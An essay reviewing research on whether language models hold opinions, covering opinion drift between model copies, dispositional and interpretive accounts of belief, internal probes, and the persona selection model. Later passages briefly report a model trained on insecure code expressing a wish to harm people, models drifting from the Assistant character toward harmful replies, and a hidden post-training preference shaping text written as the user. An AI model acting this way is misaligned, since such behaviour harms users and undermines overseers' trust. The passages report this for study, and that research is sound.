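When two copies of a model discuss a topic, their opinions often drift towards the same end point, wherever they start. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) studied this with six models and 12 statements, on subjects from climate change to pizza. They assigned each copy an opinion between −2 (strongly disagree) and 2 (strongly agree), then let the two exchange arguments for five rounds. The opinions moved closer together in every model except Grok 4.1 Fast, and most of the movement came in the first round or two.

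The researchers fitted a Bayesian model to these changes. Leaving out the gradual weakening of each effect over time, the expected change in speaker i's opinion x is

Δxᵢ = α(xⱼ − xᵢ) + β(b − xᵢ) + γ(2 − xᵢ) + δ(s − xᵢ)

The first term is the influence of the other speaker, j, and the others represent three biases. *Topic bias* pulls the opinion towards a default position b, *agreement bias* pulls it towards agreeing with any statement, and *anchoring bias* pulls the second speaker's opinion towards s, the first speaker's opening opinion. If γ or δ is negative, the corresponding bias pushes the opinion away instead.

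The two speakers' influence terms, α(xⱼ − xᵢ) and α(xᵢ − xⱼ), add up to zero, so conversation alone would bring the speakers together at the average of their starting opinions. If both end far from that average, for example near 1.5 when the average was 0, a bias must have moved them.

The researchers also negated every statement to separate topic bias, a pull toward a default view, from agreement bias, a habit of agreeing. Negation should reverse the effect of topic bias but not that of agreement bias. Topic bias explained more of the changes than any other single term in all six models, but in Llama 3.1 8B agreement bias had an effect of similar size. The default view usually resembled the answer a model gave when asked alone. Some apparent end points, such as DolphinMixtral's on a musical preference, came partly from agreement bias.

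Fine-tuning could change where a model's opinion settled. Brockers and colleagues trained versions of Mixtral on Telegram messages about climate change, using 725 messages for each of five levels of agreement that the issue is important. The version trained on the most dismissive messages was the only model to settle on the negative side of the scale. They also found that when a model's answer distribution had higher entropy, its next change of opinion tended to vary more, with correlations ranging from 0.38 in Llama to 0.95 in Qwen. This supports the finding from *PReSS* that a wide spread of answers suggests an opinion may move.

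Such an end point has some features of a disposition. A model returns to it from different starting opinions, it often matches the answer given without any conversation, and changing the weights can move it. This is better evidence of a disposition than a match between greedy and beam decoding. But the starting opinions were assigned, so the model may have been dropping a role rather than changing its mind. Both speakers were also copies of the same model, so they would share a default opinion even if neither influenced the other.

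Conversations between different models are a stronger test, and the results so far are mixed. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) found that models without assigned sides settled at levels that differed from model to model, which is consistent with each having its own disposition. When the researchers assigned sides, Grok held a strongly supportive stance throughout, while Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift towards neutrality whichever side they were assigned. *To Manipulate or Not* (2026), which studied conversations about the causes of climate change, concludes that persuasion runs in both directions and depends on which models are paired. If a model's final stance changes with its partner, the stance is partly a result of the conversation, so a researcher would need to try several partners before treating it as the model's own disposition.

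## Whether a stable pattern of answers is an opinion, and whose

The case for saying that some language models hold opinions has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To hold an opinion is to be disposed to assert a claim, defend it and act on it across varied circumstances.
2. Some models have such dispositions on some questions.
3. Those models therefore hold opinions on those questions.

Philosophers dispute the first premise, and whether the second is true depends on how varied the circumstances have to be. The conclusion follows only if "models" means the same thing throughout. It may not, because the dispositions could belong to a character the network plays rather than to the network itself.

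### Whether dispositions are enough

Schwitzgebel (2002), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, defends a fuller version of the first premise. He compares having a belief to being hot-tempered, which is just a matter of fitting a familiar pattern of getting angry at small provocations, cooling off slowly and so on. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge likewise says so when asked, looks there when thirsty, feels surprised to find none, and infers that there is beer in the house. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient. The better a person fits the pattern, the more accurate it is to say they have the belief. Schwitzgebel (2013), in *A Dispositional Approach to the Attitudes*, extends the account to attitudes in general, so it can cover views on what the law should be.

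People can have a belief without showing it. Schwitzgebel's example is Joe, who is so stingy with his beer that he won't admit to having any. His silence doesn't count against his believing that he has beer, because he keeps quiet only when someone might ask for a drink. The same reasoning applies to chat models that decline to take sides. If a model hedges about compulsory voting but reliably picks the bill that introduces it, training for neutrality may be hiding an opinion. If it hedges and picks each bill about equally often, there is no sign of a hidden opinion.

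Schwitzgebel's pattern also includes conscious experiences, such as the feeling of surprise, which the first premise leaves out. He uses these experiences to explain how imaginary creatures could have beliefs they never act on. A language model may instead have the outward behaviour but no experience, in which case it could fit his pattern only in part. On a stricter view, only a conscious being can hold an opinion, so no amount of consistency would be enough. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post on Anthropic's research blog, call it plausible but highly uncertain that AI systems have conscious experiences.

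*Interpretive* accounts require neither experience nor any particular mechanism. Daniel Dennett argues in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that a system has a belief if treating it as a rational agent with that belief reliably predicts what it does. Donald Davidson held that an interpreter must start by assuming the other party's beliefs are mostly true. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) explain in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that this assumption applies to plain matters, such as whether it is raining, and not to monetary policy. Once the plain matters are settled, the interpreter can move on to contested questions. An interpretivist could accept that a model weighs safety heavily if assuming so predicts its choices on new problems.

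Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs in a language model, because its behaviour is almost entirely text and the usual incentives for honesty don't work on it. With people, an experimenter can pay for accurate forecasts. A person who reports a probability of x receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim turns out true and 1 − x² if it turns out false. If their real confidence is p, the payment they expect is

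1 − p(1 − x)² − (1 − p)x²

The expected payment is highest when the stated probability x equals the believed probability p, so people can expect to earn the most by answering honestly. A model can't receive the money and may not care about it. The method would also fail for people's opinions, since no future event will show whether, for example, voting should be compulsory.

### What an internal representation would have to do

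Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for beliefs inside the network. They argue that a network trained to predict the next token could represent what is true because that improves its predictions. Similarly, evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans came to track the truth about many things because it helped them reproduce. Critics object that a model can't have beliefs because it only predicts the next token, but Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means of reaching it.

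They set four requirements for such a representation, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy*: it is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
- *Coherence*: it roughly obeys logic and probability, and rephrasing a sentence doesn't change it.
- *Uniformity*: it takes the same form across subjects, from cities to numbers.
- *Use*: the network relies on it to produce its output.

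No requirement is enough by itself. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined probes that seemed to read a network's beliefs from its internal activity. The probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent once the set included negated sentences, so the probes had not been detecting truth. Coherence alone is also too weak, because properties other than truth satisfy it, including "believed by most Westerners".

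Researchers can check whether a probe detects truth or popularity by testing it on unpopular truths. This test is hard to apply to opinions because there is no agreed list of true ones. Herrmann and Levinstein exclude sentences such as "Keynesian economics is broadly correct" from accuracy tests for this reason. A probe that responds to "Voting should be compulsory" might be detecting that the model accepts the claim, or only that many educated writers do.

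Researchers could get round the problem if a model's internal signal for truth were uniform, meaning the same for cities, plants and numbers, because they could then read that signal for contested claims. The evidence so far is weakly against uniformity. Herrmann and Levinstein cite work in which the signal differed even between positive and negated statements about cities.

A more promising experiment would test whether the model uses its stated opinion. A researcher could find the internal activity that accompanies a model's support for compulsory voting, push it in the opposite direction, and check whether the model's stated stance, reasons and choice between election bills change. If all three changed together, a single internal state would probably be supporting them. If only the opening word changed, the apparent opinion would be little more than a habit of saying "Yes".

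In *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, Moore (2023) argues against Schwitzgebel but uses his distinction between "superficial" accounts, which identify a belief with the surface pattern, and "deep" accounts, which identify it with whatever causes the pattern. One argument for deep accounts is that a pattern without a common cause may break down in the next untested situation. But a model whose pattern breaks down there lacked the disposition for that situation, so a superficial account would also deny it the full belief. The two accounts would disagree most about a model that passed every behavioural test without the right internal state. Since current models still fail many of those tests, the superficial, dispositional standard is demanding enough to use for now, provided that it treats opinions as a matter of degree.

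### Two models with different kinds of instability

Two imaginary models help clarify how wide the range of circumstances must be. Model A always answers "Yes" to "Should voting be compulsory?" and "No" to "Should the law require every citizen to vote?" Model B answers "Yes" 70 percent of the time and "No" 30 percent, however the question is worded.

| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding, first wording | Yes | Yes |
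| Greedy decoding, second wording | No | Yes |
| Beam search, first wording | Yes | Usually Yes |
| Beam search, second wording | No | Usually Yes |
| Two samples agree, same wording | 100% | 58% |
| Two samples agree, different wordings | 0% | 58% |

The greedy results for Model B assume that each stance has a single opening word, and they omit the 30 percent of answers that take the opposite stance. By the earlier rule for beam search, B's answer becomes "No" only when the ratio b/a exceeds 2.33. That ratio could differ between wordings, so B's beam search answer might change even if its stance probability stayed the same.

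Schwitzgebel describes a person much like Model A. Geraldine sincerely denies to a friend that her teenage son smokes marijuana, yet she sees through his denials when he comes home late with bloodshot eyes. She is confident of one thing in some situations and of the opposite in others, which Schwitzgebel distinguishes from being 60 percent sure. He says that she is somewhere between believing and not believing, and that once we have described all her dispositions, there is no further fact about what she "really" believes.

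Model B looks more like someone with modest confidence, but the resemblance is imperfect. A person who is 70 percent sure tends to say "probably" or "on balance", and to hesitate when a mistake would be serious. They don't flatly assert one view seven days out of ten and the opposite view on the other three. A third model that always answered "I lean slightly towards compulsory voting" would resemble someone with modest confidence much more than B does, even though its answers would never vary.

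If the two wordings mean the same thing, B comes closer than A to having a stable opinion on compulsory voting, because an opinion should help predict answers in new circumstances. Someone who expects a "Yes" from B under a third wording will be right 70 percent of the time, while A's record gives no reason to expect either answer. B's opinion is weak, though, and A's answers are more dependable for a user who always uses the same wording. If the wordings differ slightly in meaning, for example because only the second implies a legal penalty, A may have two firm and compatible opinions.

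Schwitzgebel sets no minimum number of circumstances. In his view, which dispositions matter most depends on why we are asking, and talk of belief is useful because people who have some of the dispositions in a pattern tend to have most of the others. That tendency seems weaker in language models, which can answer consistently when a question is paraphrased but not when it is negated, or state an opinion consistently without consistently acting on it. People can be inconsistent in similar ways. Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, discusses someone who sincerely affirms that the races are intellectually equal but often acts as if they were not, and he again places the person in between believing and not believing. But a model's assertion alone supports fewer conclusions about its other dispositions than a person's does, so a claim that a model holds an opinion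 needs direct tests of its answers to reworded and negated questions and of the choices it makes.

By that standard, the second premise is plausible for the questions that large models answer most consistently, such as equal rights for women, but doubtful for many contested policies. No study has tested one model's opinion on the same question in all of these ways.

### How steady people's opinions are

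Many people would fail a strict test too. In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), Philip Converse analysed interviews in which the same Americans answered the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in successive interviews, compared with 10 expected by chance. Converse concluded that on some issues a minority held firm opinions, while the rest answered as if at random. Survey researchers call such answers *non-attitudes*.

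If a share s of people have firm opinions and everyone else tosses a coin, the rate of agreement between two interviews is s + (1 − s)/2. A rate of 0.65 would then mean that 30 percent of people are firm. But the rate would be the same if nobody was firm and everyone gave the answer they leaned toward about 77 percent of the time, since 0.774² + 0.226² is also 0.65.

A third interview would not distinguish these explanations, because both predict that 47.5 percent of people will take the same side all three times if each person's answers are independent. Many more interviews would distinguish them, but people remember what they said and their circumstances change. Repeated questioning is much easier with language models, because each new conversation starts without memory of the last. Twenty samples per question will usually distinguish a mixture of firm stances and even splits from a moderate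 lean on every question.

In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (1992), John Zaller and Stanley Feldman offered a more charitable explanation of unstable answers. They argued that most people hold a mixture of considerations on an issue and answer from whichever ones come to mind. Someone asked about compulsory voting may think of low turnout on Monday and support it, then think of personal freedom on Tuesday and oppose it, without changing their mind about either consideration. Their answers are unstable, but over many interviews they would reflect the balance of their considerations.

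Sampling from a language model resembles this process in some ways. The wording of a prompt affects which considerations are likely to appear, and an early sentence about turnout makes a conclusion in favour of compulsory voting more likely. Model B's 70 percent could therefore reflect a balance of considerations, as a person's varying answers do.

The comparison fails because people and models get their considerations from different sources. A person's usually come from things that have affected them, such as their upbringing, work or friends. A model has learned the considerations of everyone whose writing was in its training data, including arguments that almost nobody finds convincing, and post-training has changed how likely each one is to appear. The balance among them may therefore reflect what people write, or what raters reward, more than a view the model reached by weighing reasons.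 Wording also affects models and people differently, as the negation tests showed. People can also remember an earlier answer and feel bound by it, which a model can't do in a new conversation unless the system puts that answer back into the prompt.

This last difference makes stability over time a poor test for models. An unchanged network will give the same answer distribution to the same prompt a year later, apart from small rounding effects, whether or not it has an opinion. Herrmann and Levinstein hesitate to require that beliefs stay the same when training changes the weights. They are more open to requiring some stability within a single conversation, where new information should not overturn every earlier belief.

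### The network and the character it plays

Even where the second premise holds, it doesn't settle who has the dispositions. According to the *persona selection model* proposed by Marks and colleagues, a network learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, because predicting a speech or a story requires some model of the person speaking. Post-training then refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which users mostly interact with. Marks and colleagues think it may be a mistake to attribute beliefs to the network, but sensible to attribute beliefs and preferences to the Assistant, as readers do with characters in a novel.

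Astral Codex Ten's *janus simulators* presents an earlier and more dismissive version of the idea. It describes ChatGPT as a simulator that developers have rewarded for playing one helpful character, and its friendly remarks as just as fake as those it makes when playing Darth Vader. But the Assistant, unlike Darth Vader, is the default character. If it answers nearly every user and its views influence what it recommends, those views have practical effects whether or not the character is fictional.

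The main evidence for persona selection comes from side effects of training. Training a network to write insecure code can lead it to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who sabotages code is more likely to be malicious, so the training makes the whole character more malicious. The shift largely disappears when the training prompts explicitly request insecure code, since following an instruction is not a sign of malice. In another experiment, researchers trained a network on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The network then answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. The Assistant might acquire an opinion in the same way, for example from documents that describe it as a supporter of compulsory voting.

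If a network is predicting a character, an answer that varies can mean two different things. Let c stand for a character that fits the prompt x. Then

P(Yes | x) = Σ P(c | x) · P(Yes | c, x), over every character c

Model B's 70 percent could come from one undecided character, or from several characters with firm views, with those in favour having 70 percent of the probability. To find out, a researcher could ask about compulsory voting and then about an unrelated political issue in each of a hundred conversations. If there are several characters, the two answers should correlate as they do among voters. If there is one undecided character, the second answer should depend much less on the first.

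Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the Assistant inside three open-weight models. They had each model play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost and a pirate, and answer the same 240 questions in every role. After discarding the answers in which the model had not taken on the role, they averaged the internal activity for the others. They also recorded the activity when the model answered as itself. The axis is a difference between averages:

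Assistant Axis = average activity as the default Assistant − average activity in the other roles

It closely matches the main dimension along which the roles differ. The default Assistant was almost at one extreme of that dimension, near roles like reviewer and consultant, but well away from either end of the next nine. Pushing the activity away from the Assistant made the models more likely to claim other identities. The role dimensions were nearly identical in the base version of Gemma 2 27B, which suggests they came from pretraining, although Lu and colleagues measured them on text written by the post-trained version.

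Models also moved along the axis without a deliberate push. Coding and practical questions kept them close to the Assistant, while emotionally vulnerable users and questions about the model's own workings often drew them away, sometimes towards harmful replies. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training "only loosely tethers" models to the Assistant. Near the end of a long, emotional conversation, a chatbot may therefore state an opinion that its default character would not.

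However, the study did not test political or moral opinions, and the role dimensions explained only 19 to 34 percent of the variation in activity during ordinary chats. The axis could track tone and self-description but not opinions. To test this directly, researchers could move the model along the axis in small steps and ask it about compulsory voting at each step. If its support vanished as it left the Assistant region, the opinion would belong to the character. If the model still supported compulsory voting in the roles of ghost, pirate and consultant, it would be more accurate to attribute the opinion to the network or its training text.

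The strongest evidence against treating the character as the only holder of preferences comes from Marks and colleagues themselves. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue an unfinished message in which a user was tossing a coin to decide between a task that Claude prefers and one that it avoids. When heads meant the preferred task, the model wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. The base model gave the two outcomes roughly equal probability. So post-training had created a preference that affected what the model wrote as the user, not just as the Assistant.

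This could mean that the network has preferences of its own, an idea AI researchers often picture as a "shoggoth", an alien creature behind a friendly mask. Marks and colleagues mention less dramatic explanations, such as the Assistant's traits carrying over into everything the network writes. Outside chat transcripts, post-trained networks usually behave like base models. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if the request were part of a computer file. A network with firm aims of its own would probably show them more often in such cases.

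A weakness of the persona account is that it can easily explain away contrary evidence. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed it in its reasoning, denied it in its answer and then corrected itself. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was trying to portray the Assistant and failing, like an actor with inconsistent stage directions. That may be right, but the same explanation would fit almost any contradictory opinion. The account needs to predict which questions will produce contradictions.

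### How well defined the character is

The Assistant may have no settled view on compulsory voting because nobody gave it one. In *the void* (2025), nostalgebraist argues that developers first asked networks to predict a helpful AI assistant when the training text contained no examples of one. They described its manners but left most of its character unspecified. Later networks filled the gaps partly with what people had since written about chatbots. A description such as "helpful, honest and harmless" doesn't determine the character's politics, so the model's answers about them might differ from one conversation to the next.

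One reply is that post-training fills in what is missing from the Assistant's character. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher at Anthropic, agreed with most of the essay but disagreed with its concern that writing about dangerous AI could make the Assistant dangerous. He estimated that such writing might shift the odds between a good and a bad character by a couple of bits, or a factor of about four, and that post-training has a much larger effect. The same could be true of opinions, since Dierking and colleagues found that one round of one-sided training could reverse a model's leaning. But post-training can only select between characters that behave differently in the training examples. If those examples don't involve compulsory voting, a character who supports it fits them as well as one who opposes it.

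Kind (2025) replies in *Humans Are Voids Too* that people are less fixed than they like to think, and that even someone who speaks as "themselves" is speaking as a character they have chosen. If so, an underspecified character doesn't rule out opinions, since people have them. But people still need food, rest and company whichever character they adopt. These needs may not determine anyone's view on election law, but they give a person interests that a view can serve. A model's closest equivalent is its training, which may or may not favour one side.

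In April 2026, nostalgebraist argued in a second post that assistant characters "seem increasingly incoherent", describing the evidence as subjective observations. Some measurements suggest more consistency instead. For example, GPT-5 was among the models least affected by paraphrasing in the study by Alali and colleagues. Both can be true, because a model can answer individual questions more steadily while its answers fit together less well as one person's views. Researchers could test nostalgebraist's claim by asking older and newer models the same political questions during coding help, story writing and personal conversations, then comparing how well a single set of opinions explains each model's answers.
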